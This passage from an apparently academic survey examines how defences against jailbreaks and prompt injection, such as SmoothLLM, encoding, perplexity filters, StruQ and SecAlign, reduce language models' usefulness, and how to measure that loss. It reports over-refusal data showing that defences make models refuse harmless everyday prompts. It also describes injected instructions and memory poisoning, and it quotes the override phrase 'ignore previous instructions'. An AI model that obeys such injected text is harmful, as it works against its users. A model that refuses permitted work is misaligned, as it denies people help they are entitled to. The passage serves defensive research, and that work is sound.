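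The defence doesn't know which part of a prompt is the attack, so it damages all of it. It makes $N$ copies and changes a share $q$ of the characters in each one. A "swap" replaces characters scattered through the text, a "patch" replaces a run of neighbouring characters, and an "insert" adds new characters without removing any. The model answers every copy, and a judge marks each reply $R_j$ as jailbroken ($\mathrm{JB}=1$) or not ($\mathrm{JB}=0$). The system then takes a vote:

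$$V = \mathbb{1}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathrm{JB}(R_j) > \gamma\right]$$

With the usual threshold $\gamma = 1/2$, $V$ is 1 if more than half of the replies are jailbroken. The system returns a randomly chosen reply that agrees with the vote. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025), a later analysis of SmoothLLM, defines the rule the same way.

SmoothLLM's vote is only on whether the replies are harmful, so it doesn't protect correct answers. None of the replies to a trivia question is a jailbreak, so they all match the majority and the system returns one at random. If six of ten copies lead to the correct answer, *Sunset Boulevard*, and four lead to other titles, the user gets the right answer 60% of the time. A vote on the answers would have chosen *Sunset Boulevard* every time. The expected trivia score is therefore the model's average accuracy on a single damaged copy, however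 many copies SmoothLLM makes.

How badly a copy suffers depends on $q$. If a question has $L$ characters, of which $k$ are essential, and the defence swaps $M$ characters at random, the chance that it misses all the essential ones is

$$P = \binom{L-k}{M}\bigg/\binom{L}{M}$$

The Lloyd Webber question has 69 characters, and "Lloyd Webber" and "1993" account for 15 of them, not counting the space. At a 5% rate the defence changes three characters and $P$ is about 47%. At 10% it changes six and $P$ is about 22%, and at 20% it changes 13 and $P$ is about 3%. Accuracy should be higher than these figures because a model can often repair a damaged name, but the score may still depend strongly on the rate.

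The type of change matters too. A patch of six neighbouring characters would leave both the name and the year untouched in about two-thirds of copies. In the rest, it could wipe out a whole surname or most of the digits in the year, which would be harder to repair than one wrong letter.

Robey and colleagues report a modest but not negligible drop in ordinary performance on four benchmarks, and say that developers can reduce it by choosing suitable settings. Ji, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, are less optimistic about balancing safety and usefulness this way. In the 2024 version of their paper, they warn that character changes can leave a model unable to understand ordinary queries. Their own defence makes several copies of the prompt that keep its meaning, for instance by rewording it, and votes over the replies.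 They report strong performance on AlpacaEval and on PiQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, but neither test depends much on recalling an exact name.

### Why do SmoothLLM's measured costs disagree?

Hong and colleagues found that SmoothLLM raised multiple-choice accuracy on open models by 1.4 points, but Zhang, Li and colleagues found that it lowered Llama 3.1 8B's MMLU score by 21 points. Their results for two sizes of Llama 3.1 also include retokenization, so the two defences can be compared.

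| Model and test | No defence | Retokenization | SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, MMLU | 65.6 | 41.4 | 44.6 |
| 70B, MMLU | 82.3 | 69.5 | 58.8 |
| 8B, GSM8K | 86.9 | 64.4 | 35.8 |
| 70B, GSM8K | 95.6 | 90.6 | 56.4 |

Retokenization lowered the larger model's GSM8K score by 5 points, compared with 22 for the smaller model. SmoothLLM still lowered the larger model's GSM8K score by 39 points, and it lowered its MMLU score slightly more than the smaller model's. This is roughly what one would expect if retokenization makes a question harder to read and SmoothLLM removes part of it. Grade-school maths problems are especially vulnerable because changing one digit can change the answer.

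The conflict between the two studies is too large for chance to explain. In Hong and colleagues' study, five models each answered 100 questions, so the 1.4-point gain is seven extra correct answers out of 500 and is best treated as no change. Only half of those questions came from MMLU, but if accuracy on that half had fallen by 21 points, accuracy on the TruthfulQA half would have had to rise by about 24 to produce the same average. Both studies included Llama 3.1 8B, so the choice of model doesn't explain the conflict either.

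The settings are a more likely cause. Hong and colleagues used ten copies and a 10% rate. If Zhang, Li and colleagues used a higher rate or a different type of change, many more of their questions would have lost an essential word or number.

Grading could also contribute. Zhang, Li and colleagues had a language model grade the replies and told it to mark any reply without a clear final answer as incorrect. Their GSM8K prompts include instructions to reason step by step and put the answer after a marker. SmoothLLM damages the whole prompt, including these instructions, so a model might solve the problem but not give its answer in a form the grader recognises. A short limit on reply length would have a similar effect by cutting off the reasoning before the answer. Running both sets of questions through the same code, at several rates, would settle the matter.

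A third study suggests that a 10% rate can do serious damage by itself. In *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models*, Hase, Rashid and colleagues (2025) ran SmoothLLM on Vicuna 13B with ten copies and 10% swaps. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 61.5% to 27.8%, and its IFEval score fell from 47% to 24%. Vicuna is an older model and may be worse at reading misspelt text. Hase and colleagues also counted an IFEval prompt as correct only if the model followed every instruction in it, whereas Hong and colleagues scored each instruction separately, so one garbled word lowers Hase's score more.

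Multiple-choice accuracy can stay steady while IFEval scores fall because the answer options help a model work out what a garbled question is asking. If the Lloyd Webber question came with the choices *Cats*, *Evita*, *Sunset Boulevard* and *Starlight Express*, a model could pick the only one from the 1990s even if the year were garbled. An IFEval prompt that asks for "at least 3Q0 words" has no answer options, and neither does a closed-book trivia question. SmoothLLM would therefore probably reduce accuracy more on TriviaQA than Hong and colleagues' multiple-choice result implies.

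Hase and colleagues propose a defence called RESTA, which adds random noise to the numerical vectors that represent the prompt's tokens instead of changing the prompt's characters. The model chooses each of its first 20 tokens by majority vote across ten noisy copies of the prompt, then continues from the clean prompt. At one noise level, Vicuna kept an AlpacaEval win rate of 57.7%, but its IFEval score fell to 31.4%.

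RESTA stops adding noise after the first 20 tokens of a response, which makes a short quiz a harder test of it than AlpacaEval. A trivia answer such as "Sunset Boulevard" usually fits within that limit, so the model writes all of it while reading a noisy question. The model writes most of a long AlpacaEval response after the noise has stopped. But RESTA, unlike SmoothLLM, votes on the words of the answer, so an error in one or two noisy copies may not reach the user.

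### Encoded text

Base64 is a standard way of writing data with letters, digits and a few symbols. To defend against prompt injection, a system can encode the documents it fetches in Base64 and leave the user's instructions in plain text. The model can still decode a web page, but it is much less likely to follow a command hidden in it.

Zhang, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) tested this on GPT-4 and GPT-4o in *Defense against Prompt Injection Attacks via Mixture of Encodings*. On a set of emails containing injected instructions, Base64 cut the attack success rate against GPT-4 from 14.3% to 3.4%. To reduce the loss of usefulness, they proposed giving the model the text in plain form, in Base64, and in a Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with the one three places later in the alphabet. The model then combines its three answers into one. This lowered the attack success rate further,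 to 1.2%.

The table shows four of the nine tasks used to measure utility, including SQuAD, a reading test whose answers are phrases from a passage, and MGSM, a set of grade-school maths problems in several languages.

| Test | GPT-4, no defence | GPT-4, Base64 | GPT-4, three-way | GPT-4o, no defence | GPT-4o, Base64 | GPT-4o, three-way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 43.0 | 43.5 | 43.1 | 43.1 | 37.4 | 42.2 |
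| WebQ | 34.4 | 5.7 | 46.2 | 29.7 | 7.2 | 25.3 |
| MMLU | 83.0 | 44.6 | 77.2 | 79.9 | 64.9 | 75.5 |
| MGSM | 38.6 | 19.1 | 36.8 | 53.1 | 5.2 | 52.0 |

With Base64, GPT-4's score on the SQuAD reading test didn't fall, but its score on WebQ fell by five-sixths. WebQ is called WebQuestions in the pruning experiments of Jin, Clement and colleagues. A model can answer WebQ questions from memory, as with TriviaQA. A reader who saw only the SQuAD result would conclude that Base64 doesn't harm question answering.

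The two tests probably differ in what the defence encoded. The paper defines the method as encoding "external text", such as a web page, and the passages in SQuAD fit this description. WebQ originally came with a large database of facts, but according to the appendix, the models had to answer without it, which leaves only the question to encode. Another appendix describes a maths question that GPT-4 failed to answer in Base64. So the WebQ score almost certainly reflects how the model performs when it has to decode the question itself.

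In an assistant that encodes only fetched documents, the model would receive a user's trivia question in plain text, so the closed-book score wouldn't change. The drop from 34.4 to 5.7 is a fair measure of the effect of encoding a question, but it overstates how much the defence would affect answers to users' own questions in such an assistant.

GPT-4 could evidently decode Base64 well enough to find answers in a passage, but it failed on WebQ, possibly because a passage gives the model several chances to understand a name, whereas a question may mention it only once. The added instruction may also have hurt, because it told the model that the sentence was encoded and to reply only with the answer, which left no room to write out the decoded question first. Some replies may have been just the decoded question.

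The choice of code also matters, even though every code preserves the text exactly. With the Caesar cipher, GPT-4's WebQ score fell to 1.1. Zhang, Sullivan and colleagues also tried Atbash, which reverses the alphabet. On MGSM, GPT-4 scored 3.5% with Atbash, 7.3% with Caesar and 19.1% with Base64. These differences reflect how well the model can read each code rather than which facts it has stored.

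### How extra model calls can hide a loss

The three-way method scores 46.2 on WebQ, 12 points above GPT-4 with no defence. Encoding a question can't add facts to the model, so the gain must come from something else the method changed.

One candidate is the extra attempts. For tasks with a fixed set of labels, the method adds up the probabilities that the model assigns to each label under the three versions of the text and picks the label with the highest total:

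$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_i\,(p_{1i} + p_{2i} + p_{3i})$$

For free-form answers like those on WebQ, the model receives its three earlier replies as if they came from three different people and writes a final answer based on them. It can then drop a poor reply or choose an answer that appears more than once. But the encoded versions scored only 5.7 and 1.1 on their own, so they can't have supplied many correct answers.

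A change in answer format is at least as plausible an explanation for the higher score. The encoded prompts came with an instruction to reply without explanations, so two of the three replies were probably short, and the model may have copied their style in its final answer. If the grader penalised extra words, a shorter answer alone could have raised the score. GPT-4's SQuAD score of 43 with no defence is low for such a strong model, which suggests the grading was strict.

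With GPT-4o, the same method lowered the WebQ score from 29.7 to 25.3, so GPT-4's gain isn't a reliable benefit of the defence.

When a defence calls the model several times per question, the extra calls can hide a loss of accuracy caused by changing the input. Suppose a model gets 34% of questions right with one attempt, and would get 50% right if it could read the plain question three times and combine its answers. A defence that encodes two of the three copies gets 46%. This is 12 points above the single attempt, but the encoding has lowered accuracy by 4 points compared with three plain copies. A fairer comparison gives the undefended model the same number of calls, the same instructions and the same combining step.

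SmoothLLM makes even more calls, but it gets no such boost because it returns one reply at random instead of combining the replies. The boost therefore depends on how a system chooses its final answer, not on how many calls it makes.

Counting each output token as four input tokens, Zhang, Sullivan and colleagues also found that the three-way method's calls cost 3.46 times as much as using the model without a defence, compared with 1.31 times for Base64. A developer could spend the same money on extra attempts without any encoding, and comparing the defence's utility with that of a single undefended call leaves out that option.

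## Which ordinary uses can fail while the trivia score holds?

The defences in the previous section rewrite or encode every prompt, including trivia questions. Many other defences act only on certain inputs, and trivia questions are rarely among them. The Lloyd Webber example is a single short, grammatical, harmless question with no document attached. A filter for gibberish should let it through, a detector that checks web pages for hidden instructions has no page to check, and a model trained to ignore a second instruction receives only one.

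For a screening defence, the most that a quiz can reveal is easy to write down. If the defence leaves a question and its answer alone, the mark for that question stays the same. So if it intervenes on a share $f$ of the test questions, accuracy with the defence on can differ from accuracy with it off by at most that share:

$$|A_{\text{on}} - A_{\text{off}}| \le f$$

If the model always gives the same reply to the same input, a defence that intervenes on none of the quiz questions will show no loss on the quiz, however many emails or contracts it blocks elsewhere. This reasoning doesn't cover defences that change the model's weights, because those can affect every reply. But training can also cause bad behaviour that appears only with certain kinds of prompt, and a quiz can miss that too.

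### Defences that had nothing to block

Some assistants save notes from past conversations and look them up later. In memory poisoning, an attacker inserts malicious text into those notes. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) measured how four defences against this affect performance when nobody is attacking. The test used the first 150 turns of five long conversations from LoCoMo, a benchmark that pairs dialogues with questions about them. Each run had 255 questions, and Bhowmik ran every condition three times.

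Two of the defences each screened 2,250 turns and blocked none. One searches for phrases typical of injections, such as "ignore previous instructions", and found none in these conversations. The other blocks turns that didn't come from the user, but LoCoMo doesn't record where a turn came from and the test software treated every turn as the user's, so it couldn't have blocked any.

Accuracy still rose by 0.7 points with the first defence and 0.8 with the second. Bhowmik treats both changes as noise, because the assistant saves slightly different notes each time it processes a conversation. On one conversation the score rose by 9 points with nothing blocked, a difference of three answers out of 33.

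So these two defences do no harm in conversations that contain nothing for them to block. But the first could interfere when a programmer discusses system prompts with the assistant, because it also searches for that phrase, and the second would stop a product from saving notes from web pages and emails.

Accuracy can also hold when a defence does intervene. A third defence asks a model whether each retrieved note seems trustworthy and drops the ones that don't. It dropped at least one note for 14.9% of questions, yet accuracy rose by only 0.6 points. A review of 50 dropped notes found good reason to drop only two. Of the other 48, 26 were relevant to the question, but a correct answer became wrong in only three of those cases. The assistant could usually still answer using the notes that remained. But if someone asked it to list everything it remembered about a topic, the list might leave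 out information from the dropped notes.

### A filter that blocks everyday messages

The perplexity filter is a more worrying case. It scores a text of $n$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$ by how improbable a language model finds it:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\right)$$

The filter blocks any prompt that scores above a chosen threshold, because the strings attackers find by automated search often look like gibberish and score very high. In *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, Zhang and colleagues tested the filter on maths problems, on everyday messages from the Open Assistant collection, and on the safe but suspicious-sounding prompts in XSTest. The table shows results without and with the filter for three of their models.

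| Model | GSM8K accuracy | Everyday messages fully refused | XSTest safe prompts fully refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81% → 81% | 1.6% → 42.9% | 4.8% → 18.0% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 55% → 55% | 2.0% → 43.3% | 0.4% → 11.6% |
| Qwen2 7B | 80% → 80% | 1.6% → 43.3% | 8.0% → 18.4% |

Accuracy on exam questions about health, law and maths didn't change either. For all six models, the filter raised the refusal rate on everyday messages by between 41 and 42 points. This similarity suggests that it blocked much the same messages for each model.

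This filter refuses everyday prompts more often than alarming ones, the reverse of most over-cautious defences. It probably responds to a prompt's style rather than its topic. Maths problems and XSTest prompts are edited sentences, while people chatting to an assistant make typos, write fragments and paste in code.

Zhang and colleagues didn't run TriviaQA. Its questions are short, edited sentences like those in XSTest, where the filter raised refusals by 10 to 14 points. A trivia quiz might therefore reveal some of the problem, but would probably understate it badly. The paper still recommends simple rules such as this filter as "often the safest default" for general-purpose assistants, because they preserve reasoning scores and need few resources to run. Its own refusal figures are a strong argument against that advice, since few people would keep using an assistant that refused two in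 five of their messages.

The subject of a test can matter as much as its style. With Llama Guard, a separate model that checks responses for harmful content, Llama 3.1 8B kept its scores on GSM8K and the maths part of MMLU-Pro, but fell from 53% to 15% on health and from 31% to 9% on law. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so the lower scores are close to guessing. Testing only maths would have missed this drop, whatever its cause. Llama Guard may not have blocked that many medical and legal answers, since full refusals of everyday messages rose only from 1.6% to 2.8%. A fault in how the program read the answers could also explain the drop.

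### A second question, or a suspicious word

*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* tested StruQ and SecAlign, two defences against prompt injection that change a model's weights. Both train the model on examples of attacks, in which the malicious instruction often comes late in the prompt. The researchers suspected that models were learning to treat any late text as a likely attack. To test this, they put two harmless exam questions in one prompt and graded the answers separately. The table gives the results for MMLU questions, in percent.

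| Model and defence | First question correct | First question refused | Second question correct | Second question refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, no defence | 68.0 | 0.5 | 62.0 | 4.0 |
| Llama 3, StruQ | 60.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 90.0 |
| Llama 3, SecAlign | 55.0 | 3.5 | 29.5 | 34.0 |
| Mistral, no defence | 45.5 | 2.7 | 48.6 | 2.3 |
| Mistral, StruQ | 29.9 | 2.4 | 19.1 | 62.2 |
| Mistral, SecAlign | 30.8 | 1.1 | 3.8 | 89.6 |

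The first question is closer to a normal quiz, which asks one question per prompt. Accuracy on it fell by 8 to 16 points, so a normal quiz would probably have shown that these defences do some harm. But it would have missed most of the damage, such as the 57 points Llama 3 lost on the second question with StruQ.

The researchers then put five questions in each prompt and compared Mistral with and without StruQ. The model with StruQ was less likely to answer a question the later it appeared in the prompt, and its accuracy fell too.

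If a model skips the second question in a prompt, how bad that is depends on who wrote the question. StruQ divides a prompt into trusted instructions and untrusted data, and trains the model to ignore instructions in the data. The model should ignore a stray question at the end of a web page. But if a user asks when a museum opens and whether it is free on Sundays, the model should answer both.

StruQ also made Llama 3's replies to exam questions much shorter, and the researchers link this to the model's lower accuracy. A trivia answer needs only a few words, so the trivia score could easily stay the same even if a defence cuts long explanations short.

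Single words can also lead a detector to block a harmless prompt. The same study tested five prompt-injection detectors on 113 harmless prompts that each contained three words common in attacks. "Override" and "sudo" are typical of such words, and programmers use both often. The study then removed those words and tested the prompts again. The table shows the percentage of harmless prompts each detector blocked.

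| Detector | Ordinary prompts | Prompts with attack-like words | Same prompts, words removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8 | 53.9 | 23.8 |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1 | 58.5 | 47.7 |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4 | 11.5 | 1.7 |
| FMOPS | 65.3 | 86.7 | 78.7 |
| Deepset | 65.9 | 87.6 | 86.7 |

The paper presents the last column as evidence that these words cause the blocking. The ProtectAI v2 result supports this well, since its blocking rate fell by 30 points when they were removed. The support is much weaker for Lakera Guard, which still blocked nearly half of the prompts without those words. Something else about the prompts must have triggered it, perhaps their topic or phrasing.

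FMOPS and Deepset block about two-thirds of ordinary harmless prompts, so almost any utility test should detect the problem. A trivia quiz is more likely to miss the harmless prompts that ProtectAI v2 and Lakera Guard block, because trivia questions seldom contain words like "override".

A defence can make a model refuse fewer ordinary prompts but more prompts that contain attack-like words. For example, SecAlign lowered Llama 3's refusals of ordinary safe prompts from 2.2% to zero, but raised its refusals of prompts with attack-like words from 7.1% to 15.9%.

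### Solved examples in the prompt

Few-shot tests put several questions in one prompt and give the answers to all but the last. In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared three defences with and without these answered examples.

SecAlign++, which they call SecAlign for short, is a later version of the fine-tuning method above, and Meta-SecAlign-70B is Llama 3.3 70B trained with it. ASIDE retrains the whole model and rotates the vectors that represent untrusted text so the model can tell data from instructions. Heads of Security, their own method, keeps the original weights unchanged and adds a small set of learned numbers, 46,080 for Llama 3.3 70B, that control how much each part of the model attends to untrusted text.

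The researchers marked everything in these prompts as trusted, so ideally the defences would have changed nothing. The table shows accuracy in percent by number of solved examples.

| Model and defence | MMLU, none | MMLU, five | GSM8K, none | GSM8K, one | GSM8K, eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.5 | 82.8 | 93.0 | 93.7 | 95.7 |
| with SecAlign | 84.5 | 28.4 | 92.2 | 2.0 | 68.0 |
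| with Heads of Security | 85.0 | 82.4 | 92.9 | 93.2 | 95.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 83.0 | 82.3 | 91.4 | 93.6 | 95.6 |
| with SecAlign | 82.8 | 54.4 | 93.3 | 70.9 | 91.8 |
| with ASIDE | 83.2 | 74.1 | 91.3 | 93.2 | 93.6 |
| with Heads of Security | 83.2 | 80.0 | 90.5 | 92.3 | 94.6 |

Without examples in the prompt, every defended model scores within two points of its undefended version. With five examples, Meta-SecAlign-70B drops from 84.5% to 28.4% on MMLU. Shilov and colleagues read its replies and found that it often answered one of the examples instead of the final question.

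The scores fit that explanation. A model that answers the wrong multiple-choice question still picks the right letter about a quarter of the time, slightly below the 28.4% score. GSM8K answers are numbers, so a solution to the wrong problem almost never matches, and the score with one example is 2.0%. It is less clear why eight examples do much less harm than one. Perhaps a longer run of solved problems makes it more obvious which one still needs an answer.

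The researchers suspect that the training data caused the problem. All three defences were trained on single requests, and fine-tuning may have produced behaviour that suits only that format. They add that more varied data might fix the problem.

TriviaQA could give opposite and equally misleading results for a model like this, depending on whether the prompt includes examples. With no examples, the defence would probably appear harmless. With five, the score could collapse because the model was answering the wrong question, and a reader might mistakenly conclude that the defence had erased its general knowledge. Suppose one solved example asks for Madame Bovary's first name and the final question is the one about Lloyd Webber. A reply of "Emma" would reveal this mistake, so evaluators should count wrong replies that repeat an answer from the examples.

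This problem also affects use outside benchmarks. People often paste in an example or two to show the format they want, and a customer-service team might include several sample replies in every prompt.

ASIDE's loss on five-shot MMLU is smaller, from 82.3% for the undefended model to 74.1%, and it loses only two points on eight-shot GSM8K. So even a few-shot test on one benchmark doesn't reliably predict the result on another.

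### Later turns and tools

Shilov and colleagues tested multi-turn conversation with 100 conversations of three unrelated requests each. In each conversation, they included text to work on with one request and marked that text as untrusted. Undefended Llama 3.3 70B carried out 97–100% of the requests at every turn. Meta-SecAlign-70B carried out only 43% of the second requests when the untrusted text came with them. When the text came with the first request, the model carried out 71% of the second requests and 82% of the third, although those turns contained nothing untrusted.

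In the transcripts, the model kept responding to earlier requests instead of the current one. In one conversation, the user asked about Thai food and then supplied text about chocolate chip cookies, but the model ignored the text and wrote a recipe for pad thai. When the user next asked why it is a bad idea to give a mouse a cookie, the model returned to the recipe.

Tool use can fail even when other test scores hold. GPT-OSS-20B defended with ASIDE scored within 1.4 points of the undefended model on four tests given without solved examples, but it almost never produced a usable tool call. It completed 10% of the tasks on AgentDojo, which includes jobs such as banking and travel booking, and close to none on three similar benchmarks. This failure would very likely not have shown up on a trivia test.

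Heads of Security has a milder version of the same problem. It closely matched Llama 3.3 70B on every question-answering test, but on AgentDyn, another set of tool-using tasks, it lowered the completion rate from 33.7% to 18.3% when there was no attack. SecAlign, which did badly with solved examples, raised the AgentDyn rate to 41.7%. Someone choosing between the two defences would therefore reach opposite conclusions from question-answering tests and tool-using tasks.

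### Questions that come with documents

*MINE* measured accuracy under attack with Inj-TriviaQA, which pairs each question with retrieved text in which an attacker has planted an instruction, such as a demand to write an advertisement. The attacks succeeded in 68% of cases against undefended Llama 3.1 70B, so its score of 40% does not measure its factual knowledge.

A system can resist most attacks on this test and still answer poorly. A defence called MELON cut the attack success rate on the same model from 68% to 13%, but also lowered accuracy from 40% to 31%. When the user's question was repeated after the retrieved text, 27% of attacks succeeded, but accuracy rose to 72%.

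MINE itself is a filter that runs before the model reads anything. It divides the retrieved text into short spans and looks for a set that is close to the question and doesn't wander off topic. With $s$ as the similarity between the question and the average of the chosen spans, and $V$ as the spread of meaning among them, it maximises

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-s^2) - \alpha V$$

where $\alpha = 0.4$ sets the penalty for spread. An injected advertisement is usually far from the question and unlike the other spans, so the filter drops it.

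A closed-book question has no retrieved text to filter, so a TriviaQA score would not measure how much this method reduces the model's usefulness. Measuring that requires a test on clean documents. The paper's only such result is on a different dataset, Inj-SQuAD, where accuracy with no injection present fell from 92.51% to 92.22%, a difference of two answers out of 694.

That is reassuring for questions whose answer lies in a sentence or two, but it is weak evidence about summaries. The filter keeps five spans from a short text and 40 from a long one, and puts the most relevant first. If a span is usually one sentence of about 20 words, the filter would keep roughly a fifth of a 4,000-word report, with the sentences out of order. The paper also warns that code and tables don't divide neatly into sentences.

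*PIArena* shows how much the type of document can matter. It tested defences on 13 sets of tasks that include documents or other context, and measured utility with no attack present. The table gives utility on five of the sets and the average over all 13, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | No defence | DataSentinel | DataFilter | PromptGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on a short passage (SQuAD v2) | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
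| Questions on web passages (MS MARCO) | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| Questions on long text (HotpotQA) | 0.54 | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Finding a passage in long text | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Completing code | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| Average of 13 sets | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

On SQuAD v2, all three defences appear to reduce utility very little. But DataSentinel, a detector, wrongly flags so many clean long documents that utility on the passage-finding task falls from 1.00 to 0.08. Adding only short documents to a quiz is therefore not enough to catch this failure.

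PromptGuard seems to have the opposite problem, with a large loss on web passages and none on passage-finding. But one standard attack on the passage-finding task succeeded 59% of the time both with and without PromptGuard, so the defence apparently neither helped nor harmed there.

SecAlign++ averaged 0.58, which is 0.16 lower than the default Qwen3 4B. SecAlign++ is a fine-tuned model rather than a filter, so if PIArena ran a released Llama version, part of that gap may come from the difference between the two models. Bhowmik attributed 4.4 points to the defence in an earlier version of the memory study, then later found that a change of model accounted for 2.9 of them.

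### When short questions are a fair test

A short factual test is still useful for some applications. If a company's app answers one-line factual questions, with no documents, tools or long conversations, the test is close to a sample of its real traffic. A code completion test would be much less informative for that company.

*AlcaTRAz* (Reš, Kaška and colleagues, 2026) used short questions to measure how much a defence reduces the quality of a model's replies. The defence inserts punctuation marks around some of the words in a prompt, which disrupts many jailbreaks but leaves every word readable. On 33 open models and 1,120 single questions from Quora, a judge model's average score for the replies fell from 8.62 to 8.35 out of 10. This relative drop of 3.1% doesn't mean that the models got 3.1% more questions wrong, because the judge scored how fully and directly a reply answered the question.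 A confident reply with the wrong date might still have got full marks. TriviaQA would have caught that error because it checks replies against fixed answers.

Two other defences lowered the score much more on the same questions. A system prompt that tells the model to put safety before helpfulness lowered it to 5.70, and Llama Guard lowered it to 1.10. The Llama Guard result is hard to reconcile with the study by Zhang and colleagues, in which Llama Guard added few refusals to everyday messages. Reš and colleagues say the result may depend on their thresholds and other setup choices. If so, a quick test with easy questions can find a badly configured filter before users do.

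Reš and colleagues warn against extending their result to coding, structured prompts, long replies, conversations with several turns or other languages. Coding is an obvious worry because the inserted marks include quotation marks and brackets. A person can read past a stray bracket in a question about musicals, but the same bracket in a pasted line of Python can stop the program from running.

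## How can a utility check separate the causes of a changed score?

If a defence lowers a model's TriviaQA score from 70% to 62%, the developer's next step depends on what caused the drop. If a filter blocked harmless questions, its threshold needs adjusting. If a rewriting step garbled the questions, retraining the model would be wasted effort. The score alone doesn't show which happened, but an evaluator who keeps the full text of every question and reply can usually tell.

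### Five places to lose a mark

For a reply of "Sunset Boulevard" to earn a mark on the Lloyd Webber question, the defence has to let the question through ($L$), the question's meaning has to survive ($M$), the model has to try to answer ($T$), the answer has to be right ($R$), and the grader has to accept it ($G$). The share of questions that pass every stage is a product of conditional probabilities:

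$$P(L)\;P(M\mid L)\;P(T\mid L,M)\;P(R\mid L,M,T)\;P(G\mid L,M,T,R)$$

A model sometimes gets a mark without passing every stage, for instance by guessing the musical from a garbled question. Evaluators should count those marks separately, because otherwise the product won't equal the score.

The figures in this table are invented. Each count includes only the questions that also passed the stages above it.

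| Stage | Questions left, no defence | Questions left, defence on | Pass rate, no defence | Pass rate, defence on | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let through | 500 | 490 | 100% | 98.0% | 1.3 |
| Meaning survives | 500 | 460 | 100% | 93.9% | 4.2 |
| Model tries to answer | 495 | 445 | 99.0% | 96.7% | 1.5 |
| Answer is right | 365 | 325 | 73.7% | 73.0% | 0.6 |
| Grader accepts it | 350 | 310 | 95.9% | 95.4% | 0.3 |

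The rates multiply, so their logarithms add, and the last column divides the eight points in proportion to the change in each logarithm. (The column adds to 7.9 because of rounding.) About half the loss comes from questions that lost their meaning, and very little from wrong answers to questions the model understood.

The later rates describe different sets of questions, so they need to be compared with care. If a filter mostly blocks easy questions, accuracy on the rest will fall even though the model hasn't changed. The evaluator can check for this by looking up the undefended model's score on the same 445 questions that the defended model tried to answer. If the undefended model also got 325 right, the defence did no net harm to accuracy at that stage.

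### How to measure each stage

The defence's log should record which questions it blocked, so that the developer can tell them apart from questions the model refused. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) counts both as false refusals when the prompt is harmless, because the user gets no answer either way. One safeguard in that study, a prompt that primes the model to refuse, blocked nothing, yet the system failed to answer 39 of 100 harmless prompts. The undefended model refused 8 of the 100, so the safeguard added 31 refusals, all of them by the model.

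A person can check whether a changed question kept its meaning by reading it beside the answer key and deciding whether it still has the same answer. This person shouldn't see the model's reply, since a correct reply makes a garbled question look clearer than it was. Encoded text needs another check because the model may be unable to read it, so the evaluator can ask the model to write the question out in plain words. This is only a rough guide, as a model might decode a question when told to but not when answering it.

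Automated checks can miscount refusals in either direction. Bhowmik used a program that searched for typical refusal phrases, and it missed 17 refusals among 108 answers, as judged by a human annotator. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) describes the opposite error with encoded prompts, where an automated judge counted replies as refusals when they merely repeated the prompt. Those replies should be counted as lost meaning. The same paper points out that a 99% refusal rate on encoded harmless prompts would be a disaster if the model refused 10% of them in plain text, but unremarkable if it refused 95%.

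A reliable refusal count can explain a loss of accuracy almost exactly. *SoK*, by Hong and colleagues, reports refusals and accuracy for two defences: an output filter, which replaces replies containing listed phrases with a fixed refusal, and JailGuard, which makes altered copies of a prompt and checks whether the replies differ. If the added refusals fall evenly on questions the model would have got right and wrong, the expected loss, shown in the last column, is the added refusal rate times the model's accuracy without the defence.

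| Defence and models | Accuracy, no defence (%) | Change in accuracy (points) | Added refusals (points) | Expected change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter, closed models | 89.2 | −60.6 | +68.0 | −60.7 |
| Output filter, open models | 73.8 | −34.0 | +46.8 | −34.5 |
| JailGuard, closed models | 89.2 | −18.2 | +20.0 | −17.8 |
| JailGuard, open models | 73.8 | −11.0 | +15.8 | −11.7 |

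The expected and measured losses are within a point of each other, so refusals appear to explain nearly all of the loss, but for back-translation they explain only a small part.

The remaining cause is that the grader rejects some right answers. Someone has to read a sample of the replies marked wrong, with the defence on and with it off, since a defence that changes the style of replies can change how often the grader errs. The grader's effect on the score can be large. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only the rule for extracting the final number from one model's saved GSM8K answers, and accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

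Language models used as graders need the same check, and checking only a few answers leaves much uncertainty. Bhowmik's judge agreed with hand grading on 23 of 24 answers, which gives a 95% interval of 79% to 99.9% for its true agreement rate. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes software that can widen or shift the interval for an evaluation of 15 to 100 items to allow for a judge's errors.

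### When a defence changes both the model and the question

Some defences, such as StruQ and SecAlign, retrain the model and also change the text it reads. Jia and colleagues note that both add special tokens to mark where the instruction ends and the data begins. Comparing the full defence with the original system gives the total loss but not the contribution of each part. To separate the two, the evaluator has to test the original and retrained models on the same questions, each with and without the change to the text.

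| | Raw question | Changed question |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 64% |
| Retrained model | 69% | 62% |

Let $A_{ij}$ be the accuracy, where $i$ is 1 for the retrained model and $j$ is 1 for the changed question. The total loss splits into three parts:

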